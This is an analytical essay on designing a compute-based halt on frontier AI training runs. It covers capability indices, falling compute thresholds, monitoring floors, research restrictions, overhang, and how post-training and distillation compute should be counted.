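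They worry most about what the limit would not cover. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and that this AI could probably build still smarter ones without breaking the limit. A lasting slowdown would therefore need other restrictions too. They also expect an overhang of unused pre-training methods, and would be much more in favour of the plan if it also restricted research on such methods.

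They don't think any of this makes the proposal harmful, because a partial standard would still slow development and developers could add to it later. But they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post does not provide for.

They are relaxed about two of Pachocki's difficulties, the missing link to evaluations and the unknown floor, because these affect only when to slow down, and they think the time has already come. Anyone who doubts that has more reason to worry about both. A scale-wide halt avoids most of this disagreement because the failed test determines when to stop. But their point about post-training still applies, and it is the more serious problem for a halt. The trigger model has shown that the dangerous capability can be reached, and every developer with a base model of similar loss may need only some post-training to reach it.

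### How a capability index works

A capability index scores the finished model, so it reflects the effects of post-training. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has adapted the index for its own risk assessments, starting with Claude Mythos Preview.

The method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that

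expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have an invented slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88% and 50%.

Only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all the scores at once. Two models need not have been tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The method can therefore compare an old model with a new one even after the old one's benchmarks have become too easy to be useful.

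Epoch AI's capability index uses arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A gain of 10 points should mean the same anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

A capability index cannot be used to decide which runs to halt, because Epoch AI needs results on at least four benchmarks before it will score a model. By then, the developer has finished the training that the halt was supposed to prevent. An early score for a partly trained model could be far too low, as the 15-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 suggests. No method yet forecasts the index as dependably as loss, since the score depends on post-training that may not be planned when the run begins.

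### Using an index to set the edge

An index can still help a regulator choose the lower edge. When a model triggers a halt, the regulator could look at other models that score about as high and find the one trained with the least compute. A new run with that much compute could plausibly reach the trigger model's level too, so the lower edge should be no higher.

Suppose that the trigger model took 10^26 FLOP to train and has an ECI of 147. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has an ECI of 144.7, with an error range of 141.8 to 147.6, so it may be just as capable. It took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the margin k has to be about 26 to include a run of that size. The illustrative margin of 23 for a raw compute band would narrowly exclude it.

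The same procedure works for setting a loss cutoff. The regulator would measure the base models' loss on the same test text and find the highest loss among the models with similar capability scores. Open models are the natural place to start, because anyone can measure their loss and capability.

An index of general capability may be a poor guide to one dangerous skill. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its field. A small model trained mainly on biology might be as dangerous as the trigger model and still be left off the list. The regulator should therefore also give existing models the test that the trigger model failed, and take the smallest one that fails it, even if its ECI is low.

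The edge can also be too low, so that the halt stops harmless runs. This happens if the smallest model on the list qualified only because its developer tuned it to well-known benchmarks, which inflates its score. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards. This reduces the related problem of developers publishing only their best results, but it does not remove the effect of tuning.

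Scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds new results, because it refits the whole index. The regulator should freeze one version on the day the halt is triggered, so that new test results for other developers' models don't move a developer's run into or out of the band.

The regulator could then use the scores of finished models to correct the edge during the halt. If a run just below the edge produces a model that scores close to the trigger model, the margin was too small, and the regulator can lower the edge before other developers start runs of the same size. The correction comes too late for that model, but the mistake would not have to last for the whole halt.

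## Tightening the band over time

Instead of waiting for a small run to match the trigger model, a regulator can lower the edge in advance, at the rate it expects methods to improve:

L(t) = C* / (k × g^t)

L(t) is the band's lower edge t years after the trigger model finished training, C* is that model's compute, k is the margin and g is the yearly efficiency rate. This correction matters most for a band measured in raw FLOP, because effective compute and pre-training loss already reflect better methods.

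Elapsed time counts from the day the trigger model finishes training, which may be well before it fails a test. Suppose its developer used it internally for six months before anyone found the dangerous capability. If g is 10, the edge on the first day of the halt should already be C*/k divided by about 3.2.

### How much depends on g

For a trigger model of 10^26 FLOP and a k of 10, the edge falls like this:

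| Time since training | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 6 months | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leave those below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored. If research is not limited and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, an unmonitored run could match one that the treaty bans today after ln(100)/ln(g) years. This is 4.2 years if g is 3, 2 years if g is 10 and 1.1 years if g is 60.

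Errors in g also compound. If a schedule uses g = 10 and the true rate is 20, the edge is twice too high after one year and four times too high after two. If the true rate is 3, the edge is too low by a factor of 11 after two years, and many harmless runs are stopped. Over six months, the same two errors put the edge off by factors of only 1.4 and 1.8. A rough guess at g is therefore good enough for a short halt, but there must be some way to revise it during a long one.

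### Three ways to lower the edge

The simplest way is to write the formula into the rule, with fixed values of k and g. Developers then know the edge for any future date, and nobody has to negotiate it during a crisis.

Such a schedule has to allow for training time. Suppose a developer starts a 90-day run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the edge is at 10^25. With a g of 10, the edge falls to 5.7 × 10^24 by the end of the run. It seems fairer to judge the run by the edge on its start date, since most of its methods date from then. The developer should have to apply again if it extends the run or changes the methods.

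However, a fixed schedule doesn't account for discoveries. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size would equal ten months of tightening on a schedule with a g of 10.

Most existing rules and proposals leave revisions to an official body. The European Commission can update the AI Act's FLOP threshold by a delegated act, which does not need full approval by Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites this power in its plan for a "pause button", under which an expert panel would meet regularly to revise the limits. But the AI Act has no automatic formula, as Ansari points out, so the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

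Scher and colleagues would allow faster changes. The head of their treaty's technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the change. A conference would review the whole treaty every three years, which the drafters admit may be too slow. If g is 10, the compute requirement would fall a thousandfold between conferences.

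The drafters see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it also makes tightening them harder. If the council deadlocks, the FLOP limit stays the same while better methods raise the capability it allows, so a deadlock relaxes the rule in practice.

The remaining option is to revise the edge when tests show that progress is faster than expected. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They would use a broad range of capability tests, because tests for particular dangers could miss a danger nobody had thought of. They do not say which tests to use. They also want a substantial safety margin because current tests are imprecise.

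During a halt, nobody may train a model like the trigger model, so the regulator has to measure progress on weaker models. Suppose a certain score took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach before the halt, and six months later a developer reaches it with 10^24. That fivefold saving is equivalent to 25-fold a year, or a g of 25. A schedule that assumed a g of 10 is probably tightening the band too slowly, although the saving might be different at the trigger model's level.

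Developers would also have a reason to hide such results, because a good result would lower the edge for everyone. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body's staff run the tests, which reduces this problem, but a developer could still hold back its best method.

### Who has to prove what

These options work better together than alone. A schedule could set the default edge, and a technical body could lower it immediately if tests showed faster progress. Raising the edge above the schedule would require evidence and the body's agreement. Revisions every three months would keep the rule fairly predictable, since with a g of 10 the edge moves by a factor of only 1.8 between revisions.

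This arrangement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a higher edge, whereas a fixed threshold like the EU's puts it on whoever wants a lower one. Scher and colleagues do the same for their treaty's limits but are much stricter about individual runs. They would presume that any unauthorised run beyond the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

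The burden should fall on the side of the higher edge because a developer can resume a harmless run that the halt stopped by mistake, while a dangerous model may be impossible to take back. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett explains that a developer who deletes a model has no way to prove to other countries that no copies remain.

Still, the regulator should not demand proof that nobody could provide. The rule could state in advance what evidence the regulator would accept, such as small training runs showing that a year of new methods saved less compute than the schedule assumed.

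### The case for raising thresholds

Some thresholds should arguably rise over time. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including many behind the frontier.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a model in which hardware prices determine how many operations a developer can buy, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. An improvement in either lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also raises the performance that a given budget can buy, so the biggest spenders can reach new capabilities before anyone else (the performance effect).

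The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimated, g is 10, and the price of an operation halves every two years. Matching a frontier model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then cost about $5 million a year later and $350,000 the year after.

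A regulator that wants to examine the most advanced models should raise its threshold as the frontier moves, which is a reasonable argument for raising the EU's threshold. A halt has to stop others from reaching a capability that the trigger model already has, so the lower edge of its band has to fall over time.

Better defences are a stronger reason to relax a halt. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their best models to protect people from weaker ones, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do. They warn that this may not work in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

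A halt also weakens this kind of defence. It stops the leaders from training better models, while efficiency gains help everyone else catch up. The leaders would still have more chips, so they could run more copies of their models, but their advantage in quality would shrink. Other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, do not depend on that advantage. If such defences made the trigger model's capability safe enough, the regulator could lift the halt. Until then, raising the edge on a fixed schedule would be a poor idea, because nobody knows how quickly defences will improve.

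### Where monitoring runs out

As the edge falls, it eventually reaches runs that need only a few chips. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored data centres, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The calculation is correct if the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their 16-bit peak speed to about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and achieve half of that peak:

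10^24 / (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic". The run would take four years with 16-bit arithmetic, or 3.3 years with 8-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation.

The next table shows how long 16 H100s would need to complete a run at the edge as the edge falls. It uses the faster assumptions and the same starting edge of 10^25 FLOP.

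| Years since training | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 6.7 years | 2 years | 4 months |
| 2 | 2.2 years | 73 days | 2 days |
| 3 | 9 months | 7 days | 49 minutes |

Suppose nobody would keep a secret run going for more than six months. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The edge falls to that size after 3.4 years if g is 3, 1.6 years if g is 10, and 11 months if g is 60. After that, anyone with an unmonitored cluster could break the rule with little risk of detection.

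Even these figures are valid only if inspectors can find every larger cluster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that a limit of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Like Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues are fairly confident about finding sites with 10,000 chips but not smaller ones. With 8-bit arithmetic, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in under four months, so someone could get around the halt from its first day. Sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers would help, but only where governments cooperate.

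Someone could also combine many small clusters over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they may have, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. These measures become more intrusive as the clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

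The rule should therefore include a floor at the smallest run that inspectors have a realistic chance of detecting. Lowering the edge any further would stop only the developers who obey it. The useful life of a halt that relies on compute alone is

ln(starting edge / floor) / ln(g)

years. Raising k lowers the starting edge and so shortens that life.

Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing is likely to work only while few developers can reach the dangerous capability. A longer pause might require global coordination and strict control of compute, and even that might fail.

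### Whether the halt slows the erosion

All these calculations take g as given. A halt might reduce it, because researchers need compute to find better methods and test them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much they have needed for 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

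Many innovations took little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, in several cases because they performed the same calculations more efficiently. Researchers could check those without training a whole model, although some checks still required many chips. One of the nine, a way of spreading a model's memory across chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

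Barnett then found that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers would use their compute more carefully under a cap. A halt with an edge of 10^25 FLOP would be thousands of times looser than the GPT-2 cap, and it would limit only the size of each run, not the number of experiments.

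Compute may matter more than these results suggest. The study leaves out failed experiments, most later work to confirm that a method succeeds at scale, post-training, and methods that closed labs have kept secret. Among the innovations that took significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress.

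Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give compute a larger role. In their model, spending on compute drives algorithmic progress as well as larger training runs. They derive that growth in METR's time horizon must be proportional to growth in training compute, because both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If so, slower compute growth would slow the whole field. Their experimental evidence is limited, though, and the model assumes that software alone cannot drive a runaway acceleration. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also warns that a shortage of compute could make better algorithms harder to find.

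However, a halt on large runs does not create a shortage of compute, because developers keep their chips and can use them for experiments below the edge. The compute for one run of 10^26 FLOP is enough for a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP. This could speed up the discovery of methods that work in small models and slow the discovery of methods that researchers can find and test only in large models. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger, so a regulator should assume that g stays the same until tests show otherwise.

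### Restricting research

A regulator who wants a halt to last for years therefore has to consider restricting research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues agree. Besides steady progress, they worry that one breakthrough could save several years' worth of compute with little warning, and that a different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods.

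The proposed treaty would restrict research into better AI chips, better training methods for general-purpose AI, and ways to train across many separate sites. Its technical body would decide which of this research governments should monitor and which they should ban. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general capabilities.

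To check compliance, governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But they put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and they admit that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

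Restricting research would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues call it "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They accept this because they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would create a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Their closest precedent is the American law that makes certain nuclear research secret as soon as someone produces it. The law's constitutionality is unresolved because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled it.

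Restrictions on people may also no longer be enough. Barnett warns that they would be far less effective if AI systems could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem clearly capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. METR's 2026 findings at Anthropic make that assumption hard to maintain. A research ban would now also have to cover how developers use existing models.

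A shorter halt could borrow a narrower restriction from Scher and colleagues, under which inspectors would check the code of monitored runs against a list of approved techniques. Developers could still study new methods but could not use them in declared runs above a certain size. The list would have to cover training data as well as algorithms, since Patel and Han found that better data accounted for most of the savings in their experiments.

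If the list worked, declared runs would not become more efficient, so the edge for them would not have to fall. But the list would not restrain secret runs, and developers would stockpile methods they could use as soon as the halt ended.

### Overhang and lifting the halt in steps

That stock is part of the overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* also counts the larger training runs that labs could start at once if the rules allowed them, and suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute.

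Suppose a halt lasts a year, g is 10 and the largest affordable run grows fourfold in that time. When the halt ends, developers can use 40 times the trigger model's effective compute. If the halt lasts two years and growth continues at the same rates, they can use 1,600 times as much. These are high estimates, since developers might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for large training runs.

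AI Impacts asks whether progress after a halt would resume at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been without the halt. If it catches up, some of the danger is only postponed, and society has less time to adapt to each new capability. Larsen and colleagues argue that catching up makes a limit harmful only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They also point out that other developers could steal the unused methods or learn them from leaks during the halt.

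Some people once argued that developers should advance AI as fast as possible to avoid an overhang of unused hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (If Anyone Builds It) calls this approach "suicidal" because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems.

A long halt also increases the temptation to cheat. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that a defector could gain a large advantage almost immediately by using all the banned software techniques. More companies and countries would become able to do this during the 2030s, and each might be tempted to act first for fear that another would. A ban that keeps people from discovering new methods reduces this danger, but an approved list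 doesn't, because it only stops them from using methods they already know.

A regulator can reduce the jump at the end by lifting the halt in steps, an option Larsen and colleagues mention. The steps need to account for better methods. After a year with a g of 10, a run of 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to one of 10^27 at the start of the halt. Restoring the old limit in raw FLOP would therefore allow a model with ten times the trigger model's effective compute.

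Suppose instead that the regulator raises the limit fourfold in effective compute every three months, which leaves time to train and test models at each level. Better methods multiply effective compute by 1.8 in that time, so the limit in raw FLOP can rise by a factor of only about 2.2 per step. With the k of 10 used above, the limit after a year is 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to a tenth of the trigger model's compute. The first step raises the limit to the equivalent of 40% of the trigger model's compute and the second to 160%, although the raw limit is then only 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

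The safety precautions must therefore be ready before the second step. If a model trained after either step shows the original dangerous capability and the precautions do not contain it, that model becomes the new trigger model, and the regulator must recalculate the edge from that model's compute.

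## Counting post-training compute

A falling edge is useful only if the regulator knows how much compute to attribute to each model. For a new pre-training run, this is mostly arithmetic. But a developer can also improve an existing base model substantially with a run far smaller than the original, so a halt needs a rule for whether the original run's compute counts.

### What reinforcement learning uses

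Most pre-training text exists before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes much of its own training material. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a common method. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average.

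Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and gets two right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one zero, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score the average, so the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem.

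According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), generating a token in RL takes about 2 operations per parameter. Some methods use 2 more to run a frozen reference copy of the model, to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. Learning from the token takes about 6, the same as in pre-training, so each RL token takes 8 to 10 operations per parameter in total.

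This agrees with the best-known public estimate. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the RL that produced DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, with about 2 trillion generated tokens. The underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, has 37 billion active parameters:

8 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides RL compute into writing trial answers, updating the model and scoring the answers. A halt rule has to cover all three, or developers could shift compute into whatever it leaves out. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length to each question and is trained on ten of them. For each token of answer length, writing the answers takes 200 operations per parameter and training takes 60. A rule that counted only the training would miss more than three-quarters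 of the total, even before scoring is included.

RL is also harder to measure from outside. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5% to 20% of their peak speed in RL and 15% to 35% in pre-training. If an inspector assumes 30% and the true figure is 10%, their compute estimate will be three times too high. Generating trial answers also looks much like ordinary use of a finished model, since the model is writing text in both cases.

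### How large its share has become

At the end of 2024, post-training could still account for a negligible share of a model's compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million chip-hours to post-training. A year later, DeepSeek's spending on post-training exceeded 10% of its pre-training cost.

| Model | Released | What the figure covers | Relative to pre-training |
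|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | All post-training | 0.2% of chip time |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | RL | About 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | RL | Under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | RL | Under 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | All post-training | Over 10% |

The Llama-Nemotron and Phi-4 figures, which are also Epoch AI's, are low partly because both models first learned from reasoning written by other models.

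The share grew because RL was cheap at first and worked well. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions or more. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI thinks this figure almost certainly refers to RL. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

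Tenfold jumps in RL compute can't continue for long. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that they would bring it up to the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, after which it could grow only as fast as total training compute, roughly fourfold a year.

There are far fewer public figures for 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, said in November that complete frontier post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires. McCandlish clarified that his 10^26 figure includes post-training, which sets an upper limit for most of this year's Claude models but leaves post-training's share unknown. The best-supported figure for models that rely on their own RL is therefore the 2025 range of 10% to 20%. The leading companies could be well above that now.

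Two studies reach different conclusions about how the best share of compute for RL changes as the total budget grows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the share rises, but its experiments were small and included models with only 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which the share rises and then falls, and pre-training always gets the most compute. Neither study is strong evidence about a run of 10^26 FLOP.

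Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that RL compute grew so fast only because it started from a very low base, and that further increases of that size will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this argument rests on little data and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, a fixed limit on RL compute would go out of date, just as a fixed limit on pre-training compute does.

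### Run by run, cumulatively, or with a separate limit

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP triggers a halt, and k is 10, so the lower edge is 10^25 FLOP. Another developer takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP of RL.

If the regulator counts each run separately, the new run has only a fifth of the compute needed for the halt to apply. If the regulator adds the base model's compute, the total is 8.2 × 10^25 and the halt applies. The cumulative count is better here because most of the finished model's ability comes from the earlier run.

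The regulator could instead give post-training its own limit, say 10^24 FLOP. The table adds two other cases to show how the methods differ:

| Case | Base model | New post-training | Run alone | Cumulative | Separate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy RL, large base | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | Allowed | Halted | Halted |
| Light fine-tuning, large base | 8 × 10^25 | 10^20 | Allowed | Halted | Allowed |
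| Heavy RL, small base | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | Allowed | Allowed | Halted |

Under a purely cumulative count, any fine-tuning of a base model already above the edge violates the halt, even an afternoon's work on a few customer-service transcripts. The simplest fix is to add a small allowance, so that the halt covers a run only if the cumulative total is above the edge and the new post-training compute exceeds the allowance.

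That combined rule would still not cover a small base model trained with heavy RL. That gap is reasonable if a FLOP of RL adds about as much capability as a FLOP of pre-training, but early RL seems to add far more per FLOP. A cautious regulator would therefore also cap post-training on models somewhat below the rule's cutoff.

Runs by different developers can also build on each other. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the company made by applying RL to Kimi K3, another developer's 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already been through extensive RL for coding. If each developer gets a fresh allowance, a model can pass through several companies and its total post-training compute can exceed the limit many times over. To prevent this, developers would have to pass on the compute record with the model, and the allowance would have to cover all post-training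 since the halt began.

Continued pre-training, in which a developer trains an existing model on more text, needs the same treatment. To build DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek trained an earlier model on another 944 billion tokens, using about 2 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. In backslashN's thread, Nesov guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic do this too. If compute were counted run by run, a developer could describe each new stage as a separate small run.

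It is less clear whether abandoned runs should count. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its open model took about nine days to post-train, and that each stage was repeated several times to find the best settings. The discarded attempts probably wouldn't count under the EU's guidelines. But if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts all 100. Keeping the best of ten runs is much like that, so for a halt it would be safer to count every attempt.

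### The limits on offer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, a tenth of its limit for training runs. The post-training limit would also apply to models made before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

The RL that produced DeepSeek-R1 took about six times as much, so the limit would have ruled it out. DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training would also have exceeded the limit, at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP or more. Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose RL took around 10^23 FLOP, would have been borderline, yet its benchmark scores were comparable to R1's. Under the limit, strong reasoning would therefore be hard to develop from scratch but much easier to copy from another model.

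A fixed compute limit is tighter for larger models because each token takes more compute. At 8 operations per parameter, 10^23 FLOP allows about 340 billion tokens of RL on a model with 37 billion active parameters, but only 34 billion on a model ten times the size. This is useful in a halt because the largest existing models are usually closest to the trigger model.

The limit is difficult to enforce against secret runs. The draft treaty lets people keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Those chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days under the institute's optimistic assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. At 10% of peak, which is more typical of RL, it would take a year with 8-bit arithmetic or two years with 16-bit.

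The European Commission says that under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is one-third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

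Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by another law firm, adds that a company that exceeds the one-third threshold has duties only for its modification, and that the threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Anything the original provider later does to its model, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model.

This may be a sensible way to decide who is responsible for the paperwork, but it would make a poor limit for a halt. R1's RL used only about 20% as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, so an outside company could have done the same work without exceeding the threshold. The ratio also allows the most additional compute on the largest base models, where the danger is greatest. On a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP, an outside company could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than 50 times the compute of R1's RL.

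### How much capability post-training adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposes comparing post-training with pre-training by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit without the post-training improvement. Most of the improvements surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

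If a developer applies a method with a gain of 5 to a base model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the result should perform like a model that took 10^26 FLOP without the method. If the method uses 1% of the original compute, a cumulative count gives only 2.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The cumulative count therefore solves the problem of leaving out the base model, but it still undervalues effective post-training that uses little compute, so the margin k has to cover the difference.

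Those figures predate reasoning models. o1 did far better than GPT-4o on mathematics and science questions without much more training compute, as Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out. Part of the gain comes from letting o1 reason for longer before it answers.

More recently, Cognition used RL to raise Kimi K3's score on FrontierCode, the company's own coding benchmark, from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, the score rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A company that has never pre-trained a model of that size can thus catch up with the frontier on some tasks, but not all.

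Ivanov's study of open reasoning models gives the best estimate of how fast such gains accumulate. He fitted a formula of this kind to 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026:

ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date

The term c is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index by being released a year later with the same base-model loss. Ivanov estimates c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so c is about 52% of their rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

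The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. Changing the test text made little difference. Using only one developer's models could change the result more, although 52% stayed within the error bars.

The 6.9 points are not all due to RL, because the release date stands in for everything other than loss that improved over time, including distillation, longer reasoning and any tuning to well-known benchmarks. The gains at fixed loss could also be smaller for closed models, since the leading closed developers have no stronger outside model to copy, whereas open developers can learn from the outputs of stronger closed models.

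A halt that caps pre-training loss would push developers towards post-training and inference. Ivanov is especially unsure whether his result would apply to closed models in that case. If it does, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Suppose the trigger model has an ECI of 147. On Ivanov's trend, a base model whose finished version scores 140 today could support a model at the trigger's level in about a year, with no further pre-training. If the halt doesn't restrict post-training, a regulator using a cutoff based on loss should not treat that base model as safely behind.

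### Whether a teacher's compute should count

Distillation can make all these counts look small. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from R1's outputs. Its post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation, while R1's RL took more than a hundred times as much. Phi-4-reasoning learned from the outputs of OpenAI's o3-mini before an RL stage of under 10^20 FLOP.

Suppose a teacher model has 200 billion active parameters and took 10^26 FLOP to train. It generates 10 billion tokens of worked solutions. A developer uses them to train a student model with 30 billion parameters, whose base model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain.

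| What counts | Added FLOP | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student on the solutions | 1.8 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Also writing the solutions | 4 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Also training the teacher | 10^26 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

If the band starts at 10^25 FLOP, the student model falls within it only if the compute used to train its teacher counts. Excluding that compute, as the EU does, would leave a wide gap in what a halt covers.

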